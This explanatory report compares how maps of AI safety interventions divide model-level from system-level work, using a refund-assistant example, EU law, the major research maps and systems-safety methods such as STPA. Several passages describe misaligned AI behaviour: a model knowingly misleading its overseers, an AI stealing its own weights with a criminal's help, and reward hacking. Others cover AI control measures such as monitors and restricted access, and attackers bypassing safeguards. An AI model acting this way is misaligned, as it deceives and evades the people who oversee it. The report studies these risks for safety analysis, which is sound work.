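# Model-level and system-level framing in maps of AI safety interventions

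## What do "model" and "system" mean in a map of AI safety interventions?

AI safety is the field of research and practice that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Its interventions, which are actions meant to lower the chance or severity of that harm, range from retraining a neural network to protecting employees who report a danger. Maps of AI safety give an overview by sorting interventions into groups. Many maps file each intervention under the one part or layer it acts on, and this report calls these component-layer maps. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and others in systems safety object to analysing safety part by part, because some accidents happen while every part works as designed. Whether their objection applies to maps of AI safety interventions depends first on what "model" and "system" mean.

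In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and sorted them into four categories with 23 subcategories. They call these measures mitigations and define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. The term is slightly narrower than "intervention", which also covers measures that are meant to reduce risk but fail to.

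Testing and auditing accounts for 127 of the map's 831 entries and model alignment for 9, while protections against conflicts of interest appear in only 3 of the 13 documents. Saeri and colleagues warn that these counts show neither how important a measure is nor how widely it has been adopted, so readers looking for gaps cannot assume that a category with few entries is neglected.

Maps can also influence funding. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries shape its research priorities, especially once funding bodies adopt those boundaries. A funder who divides a budget by the rows of a map will give nothing to work that has no row. Maps help assign responsibility too. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use their map to turn a vague duty, such as putting "appropriate risk controls" in place, into criteria that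 an auditor can check.

### A refund assistant and its parts

Suppose a European retailer runs a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds. When a customer types a complaint, software sends it, along with the retailer's refund policy, to a language model that the retailer rents from an AI laboratory. The model outputs either a reply to the customer or a request to look up the order or issue a refund. The refund tool pays amounts up to €200 directly and sends larger requests to a member of staff. Managers, who never see the conversations, set targets for speed and cost.

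| Part | What it does | Smallest unit that contains it | An intervention that acts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces replies and tool requests | Model | Train it further on examples of fraudulent refund stories |
| Prompt and policy text | Supplies the refund rules | Scaffold | Rewrite an ambiguous rule about return dates |
| Order database | Holds purchases and past refunds | AI system | Record each refund at once instead of overnight |
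| Refund tool | Sends the money | AI system | Block a second payment on the same order |
| Approving staff | Decide on refunds above €200 | Sociotechnical system | Show them the customer's full history with each request |
| Managers | Set targets | Sociotechnical system | Drop the target for approvals per hour |

The model is the trained network, meaning its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the behaviour they produce for a given input. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it prompts, memory and tools and runs the loop in which it acts. The AI system is the model, scaffold, tools, filters and interface as the retailer deploys them. The sociotechnical system also includes the people who use and oversee the assistant and the organisations that build and run it, here the laboratory and the retailer.

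Usage elsewhere is much less consistent. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and policy documents and counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", with some duplicates. They found five descriptions of a model, several of which conflict, in a single 2024 document from the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose wording many regulators have borrowed. For present-day neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system adds an interface and the configuration that connects the pieces.

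In practice, something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. This excludes the refund policy in the prompt and the order database. It includes a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a firm can train and attach to an existing model. Filters are harder to classify because some are hand-written rules and others are separate trained networks. Here they count as parts of the AI system outside the main model. An AI agent, which combines a model with tools or memory so that it can act over many steps, counts as a system.

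A component is any part that an analysis treats as a single unit, and the analyst decides where to stop dividing. For an engineer at the retailer, the refund tool is one component among several, while the finance director may treat the whole assistant as a single component. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explicitly allow the "AI system under assurance" to be a model alone or an agent with its scaffold. Once someone wraps that system in further controls, the result can become a component at the next level up. Sun and colleagues do not count a bare model as a system, because by their definition only a system takes input from an environment and influences it. Their usage is safer for sorting interventions, because a "system" heading cannot distinguish system-level interventions from model-level ones if a model alone can be a system.

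Two more terms come from safety engineering. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as the retailer paying money it does not owe or a customer with a broken kettle not getting a refund. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions in its environment. For example, it is a hazard if the refund tool can pay twice for one order, and this leads to a loss if someone requests the refund twice.

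*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) ties hazards to a boundary drawn around the parts that designers or operators have some control over. Its example is a company repairing a roof, where the loss is a worker's death and the hazard is a fall from a steep, bare edge. The company can put up fences on this roof, but it doesn't control the neighbour's roof. Similarly, the retailer cannot stop customers from lying, but it can decide what the refund tool does when they lie.

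### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue over whether safety work should focus on models or systems are often answering different questions: where an intervention acts, where the safety property is measured, or where the hazard arises. The answers can differ even within one small case.

The double payment is an interaction hazard because it happens even though every component meets its own specification. The order database copies in refund records overnight, as specified. A customer asks for €80 back in the morning and again in the afternoon. Both times the model looks up the order, finds no refund on file and requests one, which is correct under the policy. The tool pays both requests without staff seeing them because each is below €200. The hazard comes from combining quick payments with slow record updates.

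The retailer can speed up the database, block repeat payments in the tool, or add a line to the prompt so that the assistant asks about earlier requests. A component-layer map would file these fixes under three different headings, and readers couldn't tell from the headings that all three address the same hazard.

Where to measure is a separate question. Testing the model alone on invented orders would turn up nothing, since its requests follow the policy, but checking the payment ledger would reveal the problem within a day. Sun and colleagues make the broader point that even if a model passes rigorous safety assessments, the system built on it may still behave in ways that do not fit the model's intended performance. Conversely, the model may be easy to fool with a sad story while the ledger looks fine for months, because the tool caps the amount paid out for any one story.

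The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the EU AI Act, illustrates the difference between where a safeguard acts and where its effect is measured. The law prohibits certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front) list safeguards that a provider could use. Refusal training acts on the model, prompt guardrails and content filters act on the software around it, and procedures for reporting abuse depend on people. But under the recitals, the test for these safeguards is their effect on the AI system's output. They must demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that the system generates it.

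Sun and colleagues describe two legal disputes which show that an intervention can act somewhere other than where the harm originated, or that these locations can themselves be disputed. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, in part because it found that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The order restricted the service, but the data had already influenced the model's weights. OpenAI restored the service with better disclosure and did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the data.

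The other dispute concerned AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's model and produced sexually explicit text at scale. Its two developers argued in a Shanghai court that the model inherently had this ability and they had only exposed it. The court convicted them in September 2025, citing their changes to the system prompts, the configuration of safety constraints and the design of the interaction.

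Both sides in Shanghai may have been right about the facts, since the model could produce such text and the app led it to do so. The question of where a hazard arose often has more than one correct answer. Lu and Bengio sort recent failures of AI agents into model-level and system-level ones, but they describe the assigned level as the "primary locus" of a failure, not its exclusive cause, and they place several failures at both levels. A map that allows only one position per item can't show this overlap.

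### Two sizes of "system-level"

The phrase "system-level" causes trouble of its own, because two communities use it for things of very different size.

AI laboratories mostly use "system" to mean the software and access arrangements around the model. OpenAI called its safety document for GPT-3 a "Model Card" but has published "System Cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues link the new name to products that had come to include components beyond the model itself. These titles don't reliably show what a document covers, though. Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3 Pro is still called a "Model Card" but describes product-level safety filtering. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also uses the narrow sense, with measures such as filtering inputs and outputs or opening access in stages. Lu and Bengio use the term slightly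 more broadly, to include the oversight through which a model acts, but still focus on the software, infrastructure and permissions around the model.

Leveson's use of "system" is much broader. In the early 2000s she proposed STAMP, a model of accidents that treats safety as a result of interactions among people, technology and their environment. The hazard-analysis method STPA builds on this model. Rismani and colleagues, who apply STPA to AI, list data curators, developers, users, product managers, executives and regulators among those whose decisions influence an AI system's design. On this view, the managers' targets are part of the refund system, just as the refund tool is. If staff have to clear forty requests an hour, their approval may become a formality, even though the software still sends every large refund to a person.

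From here on, "model-level" means acting on the trained model or measured in it. "System-level" has the laboratories' narrow meaning, so the €200 threshold is a system-level intervention. "Whole-system view" refers to Leveson's wider meaning. Dropping the hourly target is also an intervention, but it counts as a change to the system only on the whole-system view.

Without separate words for the software around a model and the people and institutions around it, people can agree on a claim while meaning different things by it. Rismani and colleagues hold that safety work on the model is important but not sufficient. A laboratory could agree, add an output filter and consider the matter closed, without changing anything for users, managers or regulators.

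### The distinction in EU law

The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The Act doesn't define "AI model", but *Recital 97* says that models are essential components of systems and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Providers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation, information for the firms that build on them, a copyright policy and a summary of their training content, according to *Obligations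 of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a checklist by the law firm Hogan Lovells. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it with adversarial testing, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. Among the duties for systems, the heaviest fall on providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change either definition. A refund assistant is probably not high-risk, because the list covers uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A retailer that put the assistant into service under its own name would still be the provider of an AI system, and would generally have to let customers know that they are dealing with AI. The amendment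 did not defer this transparency duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. If the laboratory sold the finished assistant itself, it would have both the model duties and the system duties, and the Commission's AI Office would, with some exceptions, be its sole supervisor under the Act. The amended Act also requires providers and deployers to take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff, such as those who approve refunds, but does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

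## What do existing maps take as their unit, and what do they leave out?

EU legislators had to separate models from systems so that each legal duty would fall on somebody. Researchers who map safety work don't have that constraint, and few of the best-known maps use the trained model as their only unit. Some maps group risks by who intends the harm, others group research problems by where in the design process something went wrong, and one groups a long list of recommended measures mostly by company function. Most of these maps put each entry in a single place and don't record how it affects the other entries.

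### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Google DeepMind's map, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses the terms "model-level" and "system-level". It describes how the AI developer plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Severe harm is harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole. A self-driving car crash does not count, because human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time.

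They group risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, for example by having it help with a cyberattack.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing it. An agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance.
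- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

The main division is by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defending against hostile users differs from defending against a hostile AI. Shah and colleagues say an AI system "knows" anything that is present in it or in its training process, even if the system could not put it into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke counts as a mistake.

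Only misuse and misalignment get a full treatment. The first line of defence against misalignment is at the model level. Developers try to give the model better feedback, partly by using AI to point out flaws that a human judge would miss, and train it on a wide range of situations so that it behaves well in new ones. The second line is at the system level and has to work even if the training has failed. Engineers treat the model like an employee who may be working against the company. They limit what it can reach, log what it does and monitor its outputs. A monitor that uses little compute checks every output and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

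The defences against misuse also start with the model, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. They then add safeguards around the model by monitoring users and limiting who gets access. Shah and colleagues add securing the weights, so that nobody can steal the model and strip out its safeguards, and using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by patching vulnerable infrastructure quickly.

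DeepMind also explains why it considers the model the right thing to examine for misalignment. In its account, misalignment arises either because training rewarded the wrong behaviour or because training was compatible with several goals and the model learned an unintended one. Both are properties of the AI system itself, so examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "for specific inputs". For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, DeepMind says the deployment context must be examined as well. By this account, the model is a sufficient unit for one of the four risk areas. Even there, the qualification about inputs matters, because in a deployed product the scaffold largely determines which inputs the model receives.

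### Why mistakes and structural risks drop out

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because mistakes involve no adversary. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on a person's. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. Where developers expect adversaries, the defences against them should stop accidents too.

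Shah and colleagues cite Leveson for the kind of safety engineering they consider sufficient, so their map doesn't reject systems safety. They assume that other people will keep practising it and that it will carry over to AI. They see two settings where a mistake could still be catastrophic: an AI scientist that develops a dangerous technology without realising it, and military uses, where competition may push armies to deploy AI despite the risk.

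The retailer's double refund is far too small to count as severe harm, but it shows how the categories work. On this map it is a mistake, because the model had no way of knowing about the first payment. Shah and colleagues write that a major part of reducing mistakes is simply to make AI more capable, but that would not reliably help here, because a more capable model would still be reading an out-of-date order database. They also propose a "shield", which checks each action before it takes effect. A shield would stop the second refund if it checked the payment log, but not if it checked the order database. Whether it works depends on how the engineer connects it to the rest of the system, and the map has no place for that information.

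The double refund does not count as a structural risk either, although several parts have to combine to produce it. Shah and colleagues reserve that category for harms from multi-agent dynamics that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. Blocking repeat payments in the tool would have prevented the double refund. Structural causes also play out over long periods, which in principle gives society plenty of time to react. The paper's examples include a gradual loss of human control as AI takes over political and economic roles. An interaction hazard inside a single product will therefore usually count as a mistake, a category that Shah and colleagues leave to others.

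The reasons for leaving out structural risks are more practical. Each risk tends to need its own approach, often including new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone, and what counts as a solution may have to be decided politically. Better alignment techniques would help somewhat, since regulators could then require models to behave in particular ways.

Shah and colleagues say their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and they decline to call them a categorisation. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They expect that applying the defences from both areas will mostly be enough in such cases, and they leave defences designed for combinations to future work. That expectation could fail because vetting users keeps criminals from accessing the model but does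 much less to stop the model from contacting them.

### Two earlier agendas

The practice of leaving the surroundings to others predates DeepMind's map. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of problems by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, shaped much of the field's vocabulary. It defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong, using an office cleaning robot as its example.

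The designer may have given the cleaning robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean (a negative side effect), or covers a mess with something it can't see through and still collects its reward (reward hacking). Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often, since the robot can't ask the owner about every stray object it might throw away. Or the learning itself may go wrong, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket or brings harsh cleaning methods from a factory into an office.

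In every case the unit is one agent with its objective and its training. The people who bought the robot, supervise it or set its schedule play almost no part. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left it out of scope because they wanted problems that were ready for experiments. They also mentioned engineers' work on larger systems, including the formal verification of the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that these engineers had not focused much on modern machine learning.

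Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) took a wider scope. It named four problems: robustness (models that withstand attacks and rare events), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected model behaviour), alignment (models that pursue human values), and systemic safety. Systemic safety here means using machine learning to address wider risks to how people handle AI systems, for example by building better defences against cyberattacks. This is much narrower than Leveson's view, though it sounds similar.

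*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines ML safety research as *machine learning* research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial. This definition excludes a change to a manager's targets, however much safer it makes the product. Yet many of the paper's reasons for caring about safety involve organisations. It describes how the operators of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers avoid catastrophe, warns that false alarms wear operators out, and blames competitive pressure for unsafe design choices in Boeing's 737 MAX. Its list of things to do mostly leaves these causes out.

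Hendrycks and colleagues also argue against simply borrowing safety methods from other fields. Methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and they expect that methods for software will not carry over to machine learning, where nobody writes the rules by hand and errors are hard to trace to a specific component. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites them for the weaker claim that some of software safety engineering applies to AI but cannot be enough alone. If the stronger claim is right, DeepMind's confidence that ordinary safety engineering will take care of mistakes seems less justified.

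Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied three of the 2016 problems to real cases. One was IBM's Oncology Expert Advisor, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. The developers used medical guidelines and journal articles as a substitute for patient experience, so the case seems to fit the problem of objectives that are too expensive to check. But they used the substitute because privacy law kept them from the patient records. The 2016 label describes what was wrong with the tool but not why. Across their cases, Raji and Dobbe found that investigators rarely blamed a technical malfunction and usually blamed failed interactions with users and others. They picked a handful of cases to match the categories, so their findings show that the 2016 list can miss the main cause of a failure, but not how often it does.

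### Layers and levels in the maps of 2026

Newer general maps treat the model as one layer among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management, meaning that developers stack safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Its example combines a safety-trained model with input and output filters and further content monitoring. The report also looks beyond the software to effects on jobs and human autonomy and to society's capacity to respond to new threats, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the policy research institute IISD.

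Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a trade-press article, arranges the layers by time, from safeguards in training through filters at deployment to tracking after release. It illustrates them with the "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which every slice has holes but other slices cover them. This works less well when the holes line up. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both filters miss the same attacks. A map that lists the layers looks identical in either case. The *International AI Safety Report* does say that attackers still bypass safeguards at a high rate, and that some safeguards are better proven in the real world than others.

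The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a map of research priorities, goes further in using the language of systems. Its headings include "System Evaluations" and "System safety assessment", and its chapter on development follows the engineering sequence of defining a system's purpose, building the system and verifying it. Separate chapters cover control and societal resilience, the latter including institutions for AI agents. No heading in the main report mentions the model. This is a change from 2016, though work under a heading about systems may still consist of tests on a model alone.

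The most formal of these maps comes from *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024), a survey since updated to include the 2026 report. It separates trustworthy, responsible and "ecosystemic safe" AI. The survey defines trustworthy AI as AI that works as intended and resists attack. Responsible AI is also fair, transparent and accountable. Ecosystemic safe AI must also avoid harming the wider network of organisations that depend on AI, for instance through disinformation or misuse.

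Chen and colleagues list 14 constraints that safe AI should meet and tag each with a level. Seven are at the model level, five at the ecosystem level and only two at the system level: resistance to people bypassing the safeguards, and safety when a model works with tools. They rate problems further from the model as harder to control, giving correct output "high" controllability, tool use "low" and alignment across the ecosystem "very low". These ratings are their own judgements. Their reason, which is close to Leveson's, is that once developers build a model into a larger system, dependencies between modules create risks that model-centred defences cannot address.

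Their definition of an AI system does include interactions. A system consists of modules M₁ to Mₙ, which may or may not use AI, and a set of connections, where gᵢⱼ means that information flows from module Mᵢ to module Mⱼ. A "pipeline" is the special case M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ, in which each module feeds only the next. Chen and colleagues classify the Swiss cheese picture as a pipeline. The refund assistant is not a pipeline, because the record of each payment goes back to the database that the model reads before the next payment. The delay on that return path causes the double refund, and a pipeline diagram would omit the path.

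They then define safety with two conditions. No output may belong to a prohibited set Z (Y ∩ Z = ∅, where Y is the set of possible outputs), and the system's state must satisfy a set of runtime requirements Rₜ at every time t. The output condition does not catch the double refund if applied to each output separately, since each request is allowed on its own. The runtime condition could catch it if someone wrote a requirement that total refunds on an order never exceed its price. However, Chen and colleagues put safety with tools under trustworthy AI, which they define by the output condition alone. Their framework can express this interaction hazard, but their map puts tools in the category where it is least likely to come up.

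### What 831 recommended measures show

The maps so far reflect what their makers considered important. In December 2025, Saeri and colleagues instead built categories from the measures that 13 existing documents recommend. They began with four of the documents and tried sorting the measures in several ways: by step in risk management, by stage in the life of an AI system, by who acts, by the risk in question, and by whether a measure targets the technical model or human behaviour. Combining life-cycle stages with the technical–human split accommodated the most measures. They then tested this combination on further documents and revised it over three rounds. Humans extracted the measures because language models sometimes invented, merged or skipped them.

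| Category | Measures | Share | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) | Staged deployment (8) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) | Conflict-of-interest protections (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) | Third-party access; user rights (19 each) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) | Model alignment (9) |
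| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | | |

The model-level share can't be worked out from these totals, because the categories mix model-level entries with others. "Model safety engineering" includes both methods that make a model forget dangerous knowledge and filters on its inputs and outputs, which are system-level. Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities are model-level, but they are listed under operational process, along with audits of companies. The 9 entries under model alignment therefore don't prove that policy documents have moved beyond the model.

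The totals also depend on how finely each document divides its advice, since a recommendation split into five steps counts as five measures. A profile for generative AI by the US standards agency NIST supplied 203 of the measures and a British government paper another 170, which together make up 45% of the list. A Californian bill supplied 10.

The 16 measures that fitted nowhere come from eight of the documents. They include a "safety-first culture" and "company risk culture", meaning that top managers express values and give staff guidance on safety. Saeri and colleagues explain that such broad conditions do not easily translate into discrete actions, which their definition of a mitigation requires. On the whole-system view, this omission matters because whether the retailer's staff feel free to take ten minutes over a suspicious refund depends on the company's culture, which no single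 action produces.

A framework for integrating AI systems through architecture review and compatibility testing is also unclassified, though it comes closer than most entries to checking whether the parts fit together. But the 16 unclassified entries don't all follow one pattern. They also include "avoiding hype" and a clearly model-level measure, training models so that later tampering becomes impractical.

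A larger omission affects the 815 measures that did fit. Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not evaluate how effective measures are, what they cost or how they affect one another. Suppose the retailer lowers the threshold for human approval from €200 to €50 but keeps the target of forty requests an hour. Staff now see more refunds and have less time for the difficult ones. Human approval would be one measure on the list both before and after the change. Saeri and colleagues recommend research into how different actors' measures reinforce or counteract each other, and later sections return to maps that could show this.

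### What researchers publish

Counts of research papers give very different results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigns each paper to the best fit among 11 categories.

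Thirty-one papers were on better ways of using human feedback in training, and 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's weights compute. Together these made up more than 60% of the total. Ten papers were on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. Unlearning and "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that people could prove safe, had 2 each. One paper was on model organisms of misalignment, models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. No papers fell under multi-agent safety or under control of AI systems that their developers do not trust.

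The empty categories concern things outside a single model. Delaney and colleagues note that multi-agent safety deals with interactions between AI systems, while their other areas mostly concern individual systems. They expected multi-agent safety to stay neglected without outside funding, because they did not expect companies' incentives to change much. They did not predict this for control, which by April 2025 had become the second line of defence in DeepMind's plan.

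Research may exist in areas where this count shows zero. DeepMind, for example, had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems and had published "Melting Pot", a set of tests for cooperation among agents. The search missed these papers for reasons such as the wording of a title or the first author's employer. Delaney and colleagues also limited their scope to building safe AI, which excluded fixes to deployed systems and work on the contexts in which AI operates. This scope explains some of the gaps in research beyond the model itself.

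Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) deliberately included deployment in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Using keywords and a language model, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 795 academic and 383 corporate. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety research overall.

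Corporate and academic research emphasize different kinds of safety. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Papers on high-risk deployment areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, made up 4% of all corporate generative-AI papers and 6% of academic ones. These shares would be larger if measured against safety papers alone. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation and companies had 8, a much wider gap than in their overall output.

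Only four papers in the dataset dealt with moderation and filtering, even though filters are among the most common system-level safeguards. Even that count overstates the field's coverage, since two of the four are about moderating advertisements at Google. Strauss and colleagues conclude that research ties safety to the model and neglects product architecture. They blame commercial incentives and the philosophical view that danger comes from the model's potential autonomy.

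The counts are consistent with that explanation but do not test it. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have good reasons to keep some safety work private, such as preventing attackers from learning how to get around it. Filters are an obvious case. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, which cover many of those safeguards. The two counts are not fully independent either, because Strauss and colleagues reused Delaney and colleagues' data on Anthropic and OpenAI.

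### Why the shares do not compare

Comparing these percentages directly can be misleading. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, belongs to the largest category of company papers, which makes up 39% of the total. Among the recommended measures, it is an example of model alignment, which makes up 1%. This difference doesn't show that companies research alignment far too much or that governments recommend it far too little.

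Counting recommended measures gives different results from counting papers, because a measure is an instruction and a paper reports a result. Training a model with human feedback is one measure that can rest on hundreds of papers, and a company can set up a whistleblower hotline without anyone publishing research on it. The selection rules widen the difference between the shares. Delaney and colleagues included only technical research, which ruled out oversight by a company's board. Saeri and colleagues chose documents that offer frameworks for managing risk, and these favour actions that an organisation can be told to take. Neither kind of count measures money, staff time or how much risk the work removes.

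Comparisons within one dataset are safer. Strauss and colleagues applied the same keywords to companies and universities, so the gap on misinformation probably reflects a real difference in what the two groups publish. Comparing research with recommendations would require sorting both into the same categories and measuring them in a common unit such as spending.

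## How do STAMP and STPA look for hazards?

Counting measures or papers treats each entry separately. Safety engineers have long examined machines in a similar way. They divide a machine into parts, ask how each part could fail, and combine the answers. Nancy Leveson thinks this approach misses a growing share of accidents. She developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and the STPA method (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to anticipate these accidents, ideally before anyone builds the system. STPA is common in aviation, defence and the car industry.

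### Accidents as chains of failures

The established methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which each failure causes the next. Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018) gives the example of a tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and flying fragments injure people. Engineers can break this chain at any link, for instance by thickening the walls or putting a barrier between the tank and the workers.

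In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut, and work out what each failure would do to the machine. To build a fault tree, they start with the accident and work backwards. The tree's branches meet at AND gates, where several failures have to coincide, and at OR gates, where any one is enough. Engineers then combine the probabilities. If a pump and its backup are each out of order on one day in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will be out on one day in a million.

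In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in chemical plants, a team looks for deviations from intended operation instead of failures. The team goes through the design and asks, for example, what would happen if no coolant flowed through a pipe that should carry it. Leveson and Thomas still count HAZOP among the chain-of-events methods, along with the "Swiss cheese" picture, which is popular for explaining layers of AI safeguards.

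Analyzing a system part by part works well for properties that add up, such as weight. According to Leveson and Thomas, it works for safety only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in place, the parts work independently, their interactions are simple enough to examine in pairs, and there are no feedback loops. The refund assistant fails the last condition, because each payment is supposed to change the record that the model reads before the next one.

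In a fault tree for the assistant, the top event is "the retailer refunds an order twice". An OR gate connects it to three failures: the model overlooks a refund that is on file, the tool repeats a payment, or a staff member approves a claim that the screen shows as settled. If these happen on 10, 1 and 2 orders in every 100,000 respectively, the tree gives a risk of about 13 in 100,000. If the retailer made all three parts perfect, that figure would fall to zero, but a customer who asked twice in one day would still get the money twice.

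### Software and supervisors

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a 2026 paper for the process industry, Leveson accepts that parts still fail and that engineers still have to prevent this. But she argues that treating accidents as chains of failures no longer accounts for enough of them, mainly because of computers. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually contributes to an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. She writes that most losses involving software stem from its requirements, because somebody assumed something false about the software's surroundings or nobody planned for a state that later occurred.

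Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example. A car rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers drove onto ferries and switched off their engines, the movement of the ferries triggered the device. The disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the device, the cars and the ferries had all worked properly.

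This argument fits hand-written software better than it fits trained models. A language model can misread a clear order record, which looks much more like a component failure in the traditional sense. An analysis of an AI system therefore needs to cover both failing parts and working parts that combine badly, as Leveson intends STAMP to do.

Her other main reason is that operators' work has changed. They used to run equipment directly, following a written procedure. Now they mostly supervise automation that runs the equipment, and they make mistakes because they are confused about what the automation is doing. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register the ground, so the software kept the thrust reversers from deploying. According to Leveson and Thomas, the pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised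 engine power to stop faster. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment. A fault tree could assign a probability to "pilot error", but no one could tell from that number that the cause lay in what the pilots could not see.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

Leveson's main example in the 2026 paper is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. Operators were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, pellets that speed up a reaction. They warmed two reactors by circulating a liquid, ethylbenzene, through them. According to the Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), the warming began at about 21:00. The operators thought it was going too slowly and manually added heat in two steps.

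The liquid was not reaching all the pellets. Leveson explains in an earlier and longer study, *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, that the flow of nitrogen, which helps spread the liquid, was too low. The flow of ethylbenzene to one reactor also dropped almost to zero twice in the last hour. The liquid carried heat away from the wet pellets, but in the dry patches, heat from the reaction between the ethylbenzene and the catalyst built up. Hot spots formed, and the reactions sped up and gave off gas.

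At about 22:16 the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare, which burns surplus gas, to keep liquid out of it. This worked as the designers had intended, but it also trapped the gas. Pressure built up, and in the last two minutes it rose faster than the relief devices could handle. At about 22:48 the reactor exploded. Burning pellets hit two workers, who suffered bruises and second-degree burns, and debris landed some 800 metres away.

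Leveson stresses that the protection devices worked as designed. An FMEA listing the ways the shut-off could fail would not have included this case, because the shut-off was designed to close the line when the liquid is high.

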